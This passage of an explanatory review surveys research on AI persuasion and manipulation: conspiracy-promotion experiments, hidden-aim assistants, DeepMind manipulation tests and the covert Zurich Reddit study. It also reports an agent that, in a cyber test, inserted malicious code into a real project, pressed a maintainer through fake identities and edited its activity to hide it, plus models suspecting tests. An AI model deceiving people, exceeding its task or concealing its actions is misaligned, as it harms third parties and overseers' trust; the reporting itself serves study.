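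The evidence suggests that persuasiveness may grow with capability, but it doesn't isolate capability's effect. Chen and colleagues didn't test the older model alongside the newer ones, and results can change a great deal with the experiment's design. Grok 4, the only model in both of their experiments, produced an effect of 18.8 percentage points on immigration in the first, where models argued for the policy with everyone, and 12.0 in the second, where they argued against whatever each person already believed. Capability also didn't clearly predict how models from different companies ranked. Grok 4 was the least persuasive of the four models in the second experiment, even though Chen and colleagues cite its strong results on a very difficult test of expert knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most persuasive, with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 in between.

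The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Hackenburg and colleagues found that increasing a model's size had little effect on its persuasiveness, while Chen and colleagues compared generations of models that differ in training as well as size. Post-training can make a model more capable and more persuasive without making it larger. An improvement in persuasion with each generation would be consistent with the jump between the two versions of GPT-4o.

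The two studies do conflict on whether telling a model to use facts makes it more persuasive. Chen and colleagues reused the *Science* study's instruction to rely on information, word for word, and found no overall benefit. The instruction made OpenAI's models less persuasive. GPT-5 moved 20% of people to its side with a plain instruction and 11% with the instruction to use facts, while GPT-4.1 fell from 17% to 13%. The same instruction seemed to help Claude and Grok, but in the first experiment their gains were under one percentage point, well within the margin of error. The evidence for the drop in OpenAI's models is stronger because it appeared in both experiments.

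To find out why, Chen and colleagues had an AI rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Citing sources and numbers had almost no association with how much people's views changed. Suggesting a concrete action, such as phoning a state representative, had the strongest association, and GPT-5 did this unusually often when given the plain instruction. However, a chatbot may suggest phoning a representative because the person already seems convinced, so the association doesn't show that the suggestion persuaded anyone.

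The studies used different models, countries and questions, and two issues are a narrow basis for a general rule. The safest reading is that using facts made the models of early 2025 more persuasive, and that some later models are more persuasive when they aren't told which approach to use.

### Persuading people without understanding them

A skilled human persuader tries to work out what the other person knows and wants. Psychologists call the ability to reason about other people's mental states "theory of mind". *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from April 2025, needs this ability to persuade people.

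The researchers designed a game in which a persuader tries to get a listener to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. The persuader knows all nine facts about the proposals, while the listener is missing four. Learning two particular facts would make the persuader's proposal the listener's best choice, but learning everything would make a different proposal best. The persuader therefore needs to know what the listener knows and cares about, to decide which facts to reveal and which to hold back. The researchers gave the persuader this information in half of the games and hid it in the other half.

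In the first experiment, the listener was a simple program that answered questions honestly but volunteered nothing, and only relevant facts could change its choice. In the second, people played the listener with preferences the researchers had assigned them. In the third, people acted on their own preferences.

| Listener | o3, information hidden | Humans, information hidden | o3, information shown | Humans, information shown |
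|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational program | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| People with assigned preferences | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own preferences | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

Against the program, o3 did no better than chance when it had to find out what the listener knew and wanted. It asked fewer questions than the human persuaders and revealed about twice as many facts. But against people, this approach worked at least as well as the human persuaders' did. In the second experiment, when the information was hidden, o3 asked less than one question per game on average but won about half of the games. Moore and colleagues calculated that o3 would have won only 2% of those games if the program had been the listener in the same conversations.

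People were easier to persuade partly because they were more helpful. They told the persuader what they wanted without being asked, and they could go along with the persuader when doing so left them no worse off. In the second experiment, their choices were never worse for them than the program's would have been, and were better about a fifth of the time, so they weren't simply being fooled.

The researchers excluded many games because the listener's first choice didn't match the assigned or stated preferences, and the 94% figure comes from only 18 games. Newer models may be much better at asking the right questions. But the experiments show that an AI can persuade people without first working out what they think.

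An experiment on lifestyle choices found a similar pattern. According to UBC's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025), GPT-4 wrote about eight sentences for every two from a human persuader and offered practical help, such as the names of vegan brands. The humans were better at asking questions. *ToMAP* (2025) describes an attempt to give models the skill they lack by adding components that predict the listener's counterarguments and estimate the listener's current attitude.

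### Learning to persuade by trial and error

Reinforcement learning can make even a small model more persuasive, at least when the listener is another AI. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, trained a Llama model with only three billion weights. It wrote an argument for a claim, and a second model, which was not trained, then chose one of seven positions from strong opposition to strong support. The training rewarded arguments that moved the second model towards support, and adjusted the first model's weights to make such arguments more likely.

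The approach builds on Bayesian persuasion, a theory from economics about how someone can influence a perfectly rational listener by choosing what information to reveal. Suppose a council thinks a proposed scheme has a 30% chance of working, and will fund it only if the chance is at least 50%. An advocate designs a trial that the scheme is certain to pass if it would work, and has a three-in-seven chance of passing if it wouldn't, and tells the council how the trial works. The scheme will pass 60% of the time, and a pass raises the chance that it would work to 50%. The council therefore funds it 60% of the time, even though it would work only 30% of the time and nobody has lied. The theory also shows that no trial could get this council to fund the scheme more than 60% of the time.

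In tests with three rounds of argument, training increased the small model's average effect from 0.21 to 0.38 points on the seven-point scale. That was still well below GPT-4o (0.62) and DeepSeek-R1 (1.27), a much larger reasoning model. The improvement carried over to other listeners, so the small model hadn't just learned one listener's quirks. Larger models also gained more from several rounds. DeepSeek-R1's effect rose from 0.23 with a single message to 1.27 over three rounds, while an ordinary small Llama model's effect rose from 0.04 to 0.42.

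Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, likewise found that newer reasoning models were much better than earlier ones at changing other models' opinions. But models are unreliable stand-ins for people. Before any training, Cheng and You's small model moved a different listener, Mistral-7B, by 1.34 points, more than DeepSeek-R1 moved the original listener. A high score may therefore show only that the listener was easy to persuade.

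### Why people argue less with an AI

Some of an AI's influence may come from how people treat it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person and others believed they were talking to an AI. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

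Tomaino attributes this to a belief that an AI can't be persuaded. In pilot studies, many people described an AI's position as fixed in advance, or doubted that it could hold an opinion at all. People who see no point in trying to change an AI's mind have less reason to defend their own view, and defending a view helps people hold on to it.

AI may also be persuasive because of how people see it. Stanford University (2025) describes research by Tormala and Lu in which people were more open to messages opposing their views when they believed the messages came from an AI, because they saw it as better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them. Reason magazine reported on a debate experiment in which people agreed more with opponents they took to be AI. However, those participants were guessing, and some may have concluded that an opponent was an AI because it argued so well.

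Knowing that a message is AI-made can also make it less persuasive. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), people's preference for AI-made advertisements fell by 21 percentage points when they recognised the ads as AI-made. An advertisement doesn't invite a reply, so a reluctance to argue would make little difference there.

This effect probably adds to the AI's advantage but isn't its main source. In the contest with debating champions, nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI, and the AI still won. The conversations about conspiracy theories in *Just the Facts* also remained effective when the researchers disclosed the AI's persuasive aim or presented the exchange as a debate.

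### What a stronger system might gain

More facts and more speed will probably bring diminishing returns, since a listener can take in only so much in ten minutes. Limiting the AI to human speed and length reduced its lead over coached debaters by 4.1 points and removed about 25 claims per conversation, a loss of 0.16 points per claim. In the *Science* study, where conversations usually contained far fewer claims, each claim corresponded to about 0.3 points. This is only weak evidence of diminishing returns, because the experiments differ in many other ways. A stronger system might still find *better* facts. Among models with the same post-training, larger ones were more accurate, so greater capability could also reduce the loss of accuracy.

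Persuasion training has room to improve. A better reward model could compare whole strategies instead of individual replies, although the small gains for commercial models suggest that this may not be easy. Reinforcement learning also needs a lot of feedback, which costs much less to get from AI listeners than from people.

People's reluctance to argue with an AI doesn't depend on how capable it is, and greater capability could weaken that reluctance. If people are reluctant because they believe an AI's opinions are fixed, they may start arguing once they think an AI can change its opinions.

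Greater capability could matter most for understanding the listener. In the third of Moore and colleagues' experiments, o3's success rate rose from 43% to 94% when it could see what people knew and wanted, although the increase was not statistically reliable when the researchers counted the games they had originally excluded. A system that could work out what people know and want by itself might gain far more than the 0.4 points that personalisation added in the *Science* study.

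Such a system would benefit most from having several months with a person, during which it could learn which arguments work on them, drop the ones that fail and wait for a good moment to try again. The experiments provide little evidence about this, because the conversations in the *Science* study ended after at most ten turns, and even the eight-week field experiment on universal basic income involved little persuasion.

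## Can AI make people believe falsehoods or act against their own interests?

When instructed to, AI systems can talk people into false beliefs about as well as they can talk people out of them, at least for a few minutes. They can also steer people towards worse choices, although researchers have mostly tested this with imaginary decisions or very small sums. The clearest evidence on whether an AI will deceive people without being told to comes from an attack on a real software project in July 2026.

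### Arguing for conspiracy theories

Earlier research had found that conversations with an AI could durably weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could also strengthen such beliefs. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 could continue. An AI fact-checker classified 91% of their theories as false. Each participant then talked with an AI that was randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory.

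The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that the research organisation FAR.AI had retrained to comply with almost any request. The researchers allowed it to invent evidence. After conversations that typically lasted about five minutes, people's belief in their theory had risen by 13.6 points if they heard the case for it and fallen by 12.1 points if they heard the case against it. The difference in size between the two effects could easily be due to chance.

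The second experiment used the ordinary GPT-4o, with its safeguards in place, and the results were much the same. Belief rose by 11.9 points when the model argued for a conspiracy theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against one. The safeguards made little difference because the model still tried to promote conspiracy theories in 97% of the conversations where it was told to, as often as the version without safeguards.

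None of the experiments had a control group that talked about something else. Costello and colleagues assumed, based on earlier studies, that such a group would hardly have changed its views. Even without that assumption, the random assignment shows that the side the AI argued for made a difference of about 25 points.

Large changes of mind were, however, more common when the AI argued for the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory changed their confidence in it by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The AI could make many people a little more suspicious, but it less often turned a doubter into a firm believer. One participant, though, went from 49% to 99% confident that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour after GPT-4o supplied some invented evidence.

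Participants didn't seem to hold the misleading arguments against the AI. In the first two experiments, they rated the AI that promoted conspiracy theories as more informative, less adversarial and better at arguing than the one that debunked them. Costello and colleagues suggest that this was partly because people had chosen theories they already found half plausible, so the AI promoting those theories was agreeing with them. The preference may not be general, since ratings slightly favoured the debunking AI when the researchers pooled all four experiments and left out conversations in which the AI hadn't followed its instructions.

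People were more cautious about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, 1,272 participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. The share willing to post in support of the theory fell by 24 percentage points after the AI argued against it, but rose by no more than 9 points with any model after the AI argued for it. Those increases were barely distinguishable from chance. If people treat real posts the same way, a falsehood that an AI convinces someone of in private may spread less than a correction would.

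### Corrections, accuracy and refusal

The false beliefs were easy to reverse. The researchers told participants that the AI had probably misled them, and a second AI then rebutted the first one's false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief in the theory by 19.2 points, leaving people 5.8 points less convinced than they had been at the start. The participant who had become 99% sure about the aircraft was only 10% sure afterward.

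The conditions for a correction were close to ideal. The researchers had already admitted the deception, and the correction came immediately and addressed the claims each person had just heard. Someone who has talked to a propagandist's chatbot may never learn that it gave them false information, let alone which claims were false.

Instructing a model to be truthful can also prevent some of the harm beforehand. In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it was on. Its ability to promote conspiracy theories fell by about two thirds, to 4.6 points, while its ability to debunk them stayed at about 11 points. This experiment repeated the second one's plan with the new instruction, but the researchers did not preregister it separately.

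The instruction worked in two ways. In about 15% of conversations, the model did not argue for the theory, and often argued against it once it started presenting accurate facts. When it did argue for the theory, it was 64% as effective as when it could invent evidence.

The remaining effect came largely from "paltering", which means using true statements to create a false impression. For example, an AI might describe a real government cover-up from the 1960s as though it made an unrelated modern one likely. A fact-checker who examined each sentence would find nothing wrong. An AI can therefore follow an instruction to be accurate and still mislead people.

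The fourth experiment compared four newer models, which all kept their normal safeguards and were allowed to invent evidence. The results below are for conversations in which the researchers told the AI to argue *for* the conspiracy theory.

| Model | Conversations in which it tried to | Share of its claims that were false | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 97% | 27% | +13.6 |
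| GPT-4o | 97% | 23% | +11.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 85% | 6% | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 usually did the opposite of what the researchers asked. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of these conversations and openly refused in another 15.6%, so people who talked to it believed the theory less afterward. A capable model can therefore resist this kind of misuse, but the other three companies' models show that having safeguards doesn't guarantee it will.

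Claude, Grok and Gemini changed people's beliefs more than GPT-4o did, but they also wrote about twice as much, so this isn't clear evidence that greater capability made them better at misleading people. Among the three, Claude had the largest effect, though its proportion of falsehoods was about half that of Grok or Gemini. Comparing only three models is weak evidence, but the result fits the earlier finding that false claims added nothing to persuasion on political issues. Permission to lie may help mainly when a model has little good evidence to offer, which is usually the case when it defends a conspiracy theory.

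Some people were much easier to influence than others. Costello and colleagues estimated how far apart the two kinds of conversation would leave the same person's views. The difference averaged 39 points for the most easily influenced quarter of participants and 17.5 points for the least easily influenced quarter. People who trusted AI more were easier to influence, while frequent users of AI were less easily influenced. Political views, religion and age made no reliable difference. Even the most resistant quarter were influenced, but everyone in the experiments had started out undecided, so the results don't show whether an AI could convince someone who firmly believes that astronauts landed on the Moon that they didn't.

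### Assistants with a hidden aim

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI could steer people towards choices that would harm them. They asked 233 participants to imagine themselves in everyday situations. Some had to choose a product or service, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medication, while others had to decide how to handle an emotional problem, such as a conflict with a close friend.

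Each situation came with four options, only one of which was good. The bad purchases included a suspiciously cheap product with few or no reviews, one that exceeded the budget, and one with a subscription that would cost more in the long run. The bad responses to emotional problems were withdrawing, venting and blaming oneself. Participants rated all four options, discussed them with an assistant based on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and then rated them again.

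The assistant came in three versions. The first tried to help. The second had a hidden aim of steering the person towards a particular bad option. The third had the same aim and a list of manipulation strategies from psychological research.

With either manipulative assistant, participants switched to a harmful purchase in about 60% of cases. With the helpful assistant, they did so in 28% of cases according to the paper's results, or 36% according to its abstract. For emotional problems, the figures were about 42% with the manipulative assistants and 13% with the helpful one. Participants were more resistant on emotional problems, perhaps because they relied on their own intuition about friends and colleagues.

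Giving the AI the list of strategies made almost no difference to these rates. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden aim is enough and that manipulating people this way takes no expertise. That conclusion is somewhat overstated, because even the version without the list was given each participant's personality traits and told to consider their psychological vulnerabilities. A company that only told its assistant to favour a particular product might have less influence.

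Few participants seemed to notice the manipulation. Between 76% and 87% described the manipulative assistants as helpful. When commenting on purchases, 13% of those who had used the version without the list and 29% of those who had used the version with it mentioned signs of a hidden motive. For emotional problems, fewer than 10% did in either group. The researchers didn't ask about hidden motives directly, so more people may have been suspicious without saying so.

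The experiment shows that biased advice can change which option people prefer, but the choices were hypothetical, so it doesn't show that people would act on the advice. Participants chose among made-up, unbranded products for an imaginary customer, so they had no money to lose and no independent reviews to look up. A real customer would have more reason to be careful and more ways to check. On the other hand, the researchers excluded people with health conditions that might have made them vulnerable to distress, and someone who was actually lonely or in debt might be easier to manipulate.

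The study also had no group that decided without an AI. Participants with the helpful assistant switched to the *best* purchase in 32% of cases, compared with about 5% for participants with a manipulative assistant. The gap between the groups therefore reflects both the benefit of good advice and the harm of bad advice.

### Google DeepMind's tests and threshold

Developers have begun testing their own models for manipulation. The most extensive published tests are the nine studies that Akbulut and colleagues ran at Google DeepMind, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The decisions were more realistic than those in Sabour and colleagues' work, because participants believed they were giving up real money. They could donate part of a bonus to a campaign group, invest it, or exchange it for a trial of a food supplement. The researchers explained afterwards that the campaign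 groups, investments and supplements were fictitious.

Participants either talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, or read a set of one-sided information cards. The studies therefore measured what a conversation added to slanted text. The results depended heavily on the subject:

- On public policy, the AI changed more opinions than the cards did and got more people to agree to sign a petition, but it didn't detectably increase donations.
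- On investment, it changed more opinions and also led more people to stake their bonus.
- On health, it changed more people's preferences when the researchers told it to use manipulative tactics, but it didn't detectably increase the number who would pay for a supplement.

Results in India also differed from those in Britain and the United States on nearly every measure. An AI that can influence British investors can't necessarily influence Indian patients, so a single score for a model's ability to manipulate would mean little.

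These studies also roughly measure how readily a model manipulates people without specific instructions to do so. When the researchers told Gemini to use manipulative tactics, 30.3% of its replies on public policy contained at least one, most often an appeal to fear, an appeal to guilt or an attack on another group. When they gave it only the hidden goal and told it not to deceive anyone, 8.8% of its replies still contained such a tactic. An AI judge counted the tactics, and some may have been defensible, since a policy can have consequences that people ought to fear. Still, the model sometimes went beyond its instructions to achieve its goal.

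Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's plan for identifying and reducing severe risks from its most advanced models. The framework sets "critical capability levels", thresholds at which a model's abilities could become dangerous. The new threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour. Google DeepMind (2026) still describes this threshold as exploratory.

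It will be hard to tell whether a model has crossed this threshold. Akbulut and colleagues point out that researchers can't ethically cause participants real harm, so they use small stakes as a proxy. No acceptable experiment can test directly whether a model could persuade people to risk their savings.

### An agent that deceived without instructions

In all of these experiments, the researchers gave the AI a side to argue or a hidden aim. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that a model had tried to deceive real people without any such instruction. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity test in which AI agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking.

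One agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, tried to solve the challenge by inserting malicious code into a real open-source project, software whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The agent researched the project's maintainers and submitted its code for approval. It then created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

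The maintainer rejected the code. The agent also sent files to other people, and one recipient who suspected an attack opened the code in a secure, isolated environment. AISI found no evidence that the agent had caused real-world harm, although it says the agent came close to succeeding in several cases.

The agent was trying to finish its task throughout. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. AISI had not forbidden deception either, because it assumed that such a warning was unnecessary. In some runs, an error in the instructions led agents to believe that the challenge had no legitimate solution. That can't fully explain their behaviour, since agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. Most of those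 actions did not involve posing as somebody else to a maintainer, so that kind of deception was rarer.

The fake identities also concealed that the messages came from an AI. AI systems had posed as people before, as in a covert experiment on Reddit, but they had been told to, while this agent chose to on its own. Pretending to be human doesn't always make an AI more persuasive, since people tend to argue back more with a person. But the agent needed to make it seem that several independent people wanted its code, which it could hardly do while admitting that it was a single AI. One case can't show how often models would hide that they are AIs without being told to.

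The incident is stronger evidence that an AI may try to deceive people than that it can succeed. The deception failed against the maintainer, whose job was to check other people's code, whereas the conspiracy experiments worked on people who had agreed to take part and had little reason to be suspicious.

### Did the agent know its target was real?

If the agent thought the maintainer was a character in the test, it didn't think it was trying to trick a real person. Its written reasoning was inconsistent. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent noted that GitHub, the website hosting the project, was probably "genuinely real", yet treated the developers there as part of the exercise.

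Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident at AISI to find out how much this mistake mattered. An agent on a long task periodically replaces the record of its earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. They then let Mythos 5 continue with a simulated internet, so that nobody could be harmed.

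Mythos 5 continued the attack in all these replays, even with all 16 additions. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, about four additions were enough for it to usually recognise that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of its task. When the researchers also added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

So the mistake about the maintainer doesn't adequately explain the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in a kind of motivated reasoning, reaching whatever conclusion would let it continue the task. For example, it found instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project's files and inferred that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. The clearly invalid arguments the researchers identified all supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.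 They suspect that training had favoured completing tasks, but acknowledge that their evidence is indirect.

Reading a deceptive AI's reasoning may not expose the deception. If the model has reasoned its way to the false conclusion that its victim is imaginary, it may never write anything that looks like an intention to deceive.

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six did so in 8% or fewer, and two never did. These figures include attempted attacks that didn't involve influencing a human reviewer, so they don't measure how often the models deceived people.

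The models' suspicions about the test make the comparison harder to interpret. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so it might behave differently when it believes that its targets are real. Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked much less often than Mythos 5 did, in 1% of runs or fewer, but they were also much more likely to suspect that they were being tested. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore couldn't tell whether the newer models had become less willing to attack outsiders or better at recognising a test.

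## Does AI persuasion work outside experiments?

AI systems have had much less visible influence on ordinary life than their results in experiments suggest. The main reason seems to be that few people will spend 15 minutes talking to an unfamiliar chatbot unless someone pays them. Where people do want to hear arguments, as on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, AI has apparently persuaded them far more often than human commenters did.

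### Looking for AI's influence in an election

Tadepalli argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency can use AI that persuades better than human experts, the effects should be easy to see, but that no such effects have appeared. One example is the American midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans, who did about 90% of that spending, lost heavily. If the ads had won voters over late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

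That is a weak test of AI persuasion. AI has persuaded best in live conversation, which an AI-made advertisement doesn't offer. Ads that ran for months would also have influenced people before pollsters questioned them, so the polls would already have included their effect. Nobody could detect a one-point gain when the polls were off by four points in the other direction.

A few campaigns used chatbots to canvass by text message, which is much closer to the experiments. One reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10 to 20% of those kept talking for an hour or more. Out of 100,000 voters, that would be 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long conversations. Even if the chatbot had won over one in five of the people who replied, the campaign would have gained only 340 votes. The chatbot had few chances to persuade anyone, but without a response rate for texts from human canvassers,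 these figures don't show that it performed badly.

Simon also thinks that persuading people is easier than getting their attention, and that changing a view someone already holds is harder still. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That saving of a quarter to a half is useful but not revolutionary. The conversation costs almost nothing, so most of the money must go on reaching people.

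Linch rates AI's overall persuasive ability between that of the median human and that of the median professional, such as a salesperson making sales or a diplomat negotiating. The rating covers attracting attention, building relationships and inventing new ideologies as well as winning arguments, so it can be consistent with the typed contest in which AI beat champion debaters.

Linch trusts an overall impression of AI's effects in the world more than the limited experiments. That is reasonable where the experiments are artificial, but an impression can't reflect influence that nobody noticed.

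### Why laboratory effects might not carry over

The eight-week field experiment on universal basic income supports the idea that attention is scarce, because people who used the chatbot for their own purposes rarely gave it a chance to persuade them. People mostly ask chatbots for help with things other than politics.

Distrust of AI is a less convincing explanation, because Tomaino's participants were easier to persuade when they thought they were talking to an AI. But they were discussing everyday matters on which nobody had an obvious motive to mislead them. Someone who gets an unsolicited political text knows that the sender wants their vote, and may distrust the campaign whatever they think of chatbots.

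Rival messages could also hide AI's influence. In most experiments, participants heard only one side, whereas in an election both sides can use AI. If each side's chatbots won over equal numbers of voters, the result would barely change, even though many people had changed their votes. Such cancellation can't fully explain the midterms, because one party bought nearly all the AI-generated ads, although the other party's ordinary ads may have offset some of their effect. The effects also wouldn't cancel out in a contest where only one side campaigned, such as a vote on an obscure local measure.

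In the British follow-up to the contest with human experts, most of the change in opinion had gone within months. An annual survey could easily miss a change that faded that quickly. But fading can't explain why a chatbot would fail to influence someone who talks to it the day before an election.

### The covert experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion outside the laboratory by secretly posting AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView from November 2024 to March 2025. Members of this forum post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that makes them reconsider.

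*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's own summary, describes how the experiment worked. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts and randomly assigned each post to one of three treatments:

- **Generic:** the models saw only the post.
- **Personalised:** the models also received the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the author's last 100 posts and comments.
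- **Community-aligned:** a version of GPT-4o wrote the comment after training on earlier comments that had won deltas.

The models wrote 16 draft replies to each post, and an AI judge chose the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher reviewed the replies, and the software waited about 15 minutes on average before posting them so they wouldn't look automatic.

| Comments | Share that won a delta | Rank among active users | Rank among expert users |
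|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% | 99th percentile | 98th percentile |
| Generic | 17% | 98th percentile | 96th percentile |
| Community-aligned | 9% | 88th percentile | 75th percentile |
| Human | 3% | – | – |

Giving the AI personal information made no detectable difference, and having it imitate successful comments seems to have made it less persuasive. Both results fit the large British study of what makes AI persuasive, in which personalisation added little and training on successful conversations had no detectable effect. But the comparison with the community-aligned version, which imitated successful comments, is a little unfair because that version used only GPT-4o, while the other two treatments used models from three companies.

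The comparison with humans is less secure than the table suggests. The researchers randomly assigned posts to different AI treatments, but human commenters chose which posts to answer. The researchers also excluded 583 posts, more than half of the total, because they had been deleted. If none of those posts had produced a delta, and the deletions fell evenly across the treatments, the success rate of the personalised treatment would drop from 18% to about 8%, still well above the human rate.

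A delta also shows only that a poster publicly admitted to reconsidering something, and posters on this forum have asked strangers to make them do so. The experiment therefore took place outside the laboratory and without paid participants, but its audience was still willing. It supports the view that attention is the main obstacle to persuasion, since the AI did very well where people were already offering their attention.

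### Invented identities and the ethical objections

The AI also lied about who it was. Linch lists comments in which it posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. These lies make the results harder to interpret, because a reader may have awarded a delta out of respect for the supposed experience rather than because of the argument. But Linch argues that they make the experiment more realistic, since anyone using AI for a harmful purpose would probably lie too.

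The forum's members had not agreed to take part. Ho's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025) reported that Reddit's chief legal officer criticised the Zurich team and that the company called the work "improper and highly unethical". According to Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, the university's ethics board had approved arguments based on values, but the researchers went beyond these. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the university stood by its approval and gave the lead researcher a warning.

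The researchers posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, and scrapped the study after the backlash. They reported that no forum member had ever raised concerns that AI was writing the comments. So an AI persuaded people on a public forum full of practised arguers for about four months, apparently without anyone noticing, and others could do the same.

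### Two percentiles that measure different things

OpenAI had run a safer test based on the same forum. As Linch describes it, GPT-4o and other models wrote arguments like those on r/ChangeMyView, and paid contractors rated them against arguments by human users. GPT-4o ranked at about the 78th percentile. Linch compares this with the 98th percentile in the Zurich experiment and concludes that the AI did more than a standard deviation better on the live forum.

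The two numbers don't support that comparison because they measure different things. OpenAI's contractors judged how good an argument was, while the Zurich figure depends on whether the person who held the opinion changed their mind. OpenAI ranked the AI against other arguments, but the Zurich team ranked its overall success rate against those of individual users with at least 30 comments in the previous year. Human comments earned a delta only about 3% of the time, so a typical user with 30 comments would have about one, and a few more can lift someone past a large share of the forum. In the Zurich results, doubling the success rate from 9% to 18% moved the AI up only 11 percentiles because it had already passed most users.

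The AI systems differed as well. The Zurich comments that reached the 98th and 99th percentiles came from a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, although Linch attributes the result to GPT-4o. Each comment was the best of 16 drafts and could use invented life stories. So we can't tell from the gap between 78 and 98 how much OpenAI's test underestimated GPT-4o.

### Influence campaigns

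Governments and their contractors have tried to use AI for political influence for years, mostly with poor results. OpenAI rates the campaigns it finds on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. A campaign rated 1 stays on a single platform, while one rated 2 appears on several with little sign that real people picked up its content. OpenAI disclosed its first five cases in May 2024 and rated none above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024).

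In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two more campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. The ratings in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) show that these campaigns had spread much further.

| Activity | Rating | What it achieved |
|---|---|---|
| First five campaigns (2024) | 2 or lower | Little or no real audience |
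| Iranian social media comments | 2 | Few likes, views or replies |
| Iranian articles | 4 | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets |
| Russian campaign in Latin America | 5 | News coverage and a politician's response |

In November 2026, Tadepalli called such campaigns "hilariously" ineffective but supported this with the 2024 cases. The Russian campaign makes that description out of date, but it isn't a clear success for AI persuasion, because AI did little of the persuading. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors.

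The operators' best-known success was in Peru, where they said they had posed as a regional education authority and got schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event, and a far-right member of the European Parliament responded after the story reached Poland. A forger could have carried out the same impersonation without AI. The operators also claimed responsibility for unrelated events, so their reports don't reliably show how much influence they had.

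AI helped the Iranian campaign more. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and write pitches to editors. Darren Linvill, who studies influence campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have found it much harder to produce such authentic-looking writing a few years ago. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that one of the outlets had nearly two million Facebook followers.

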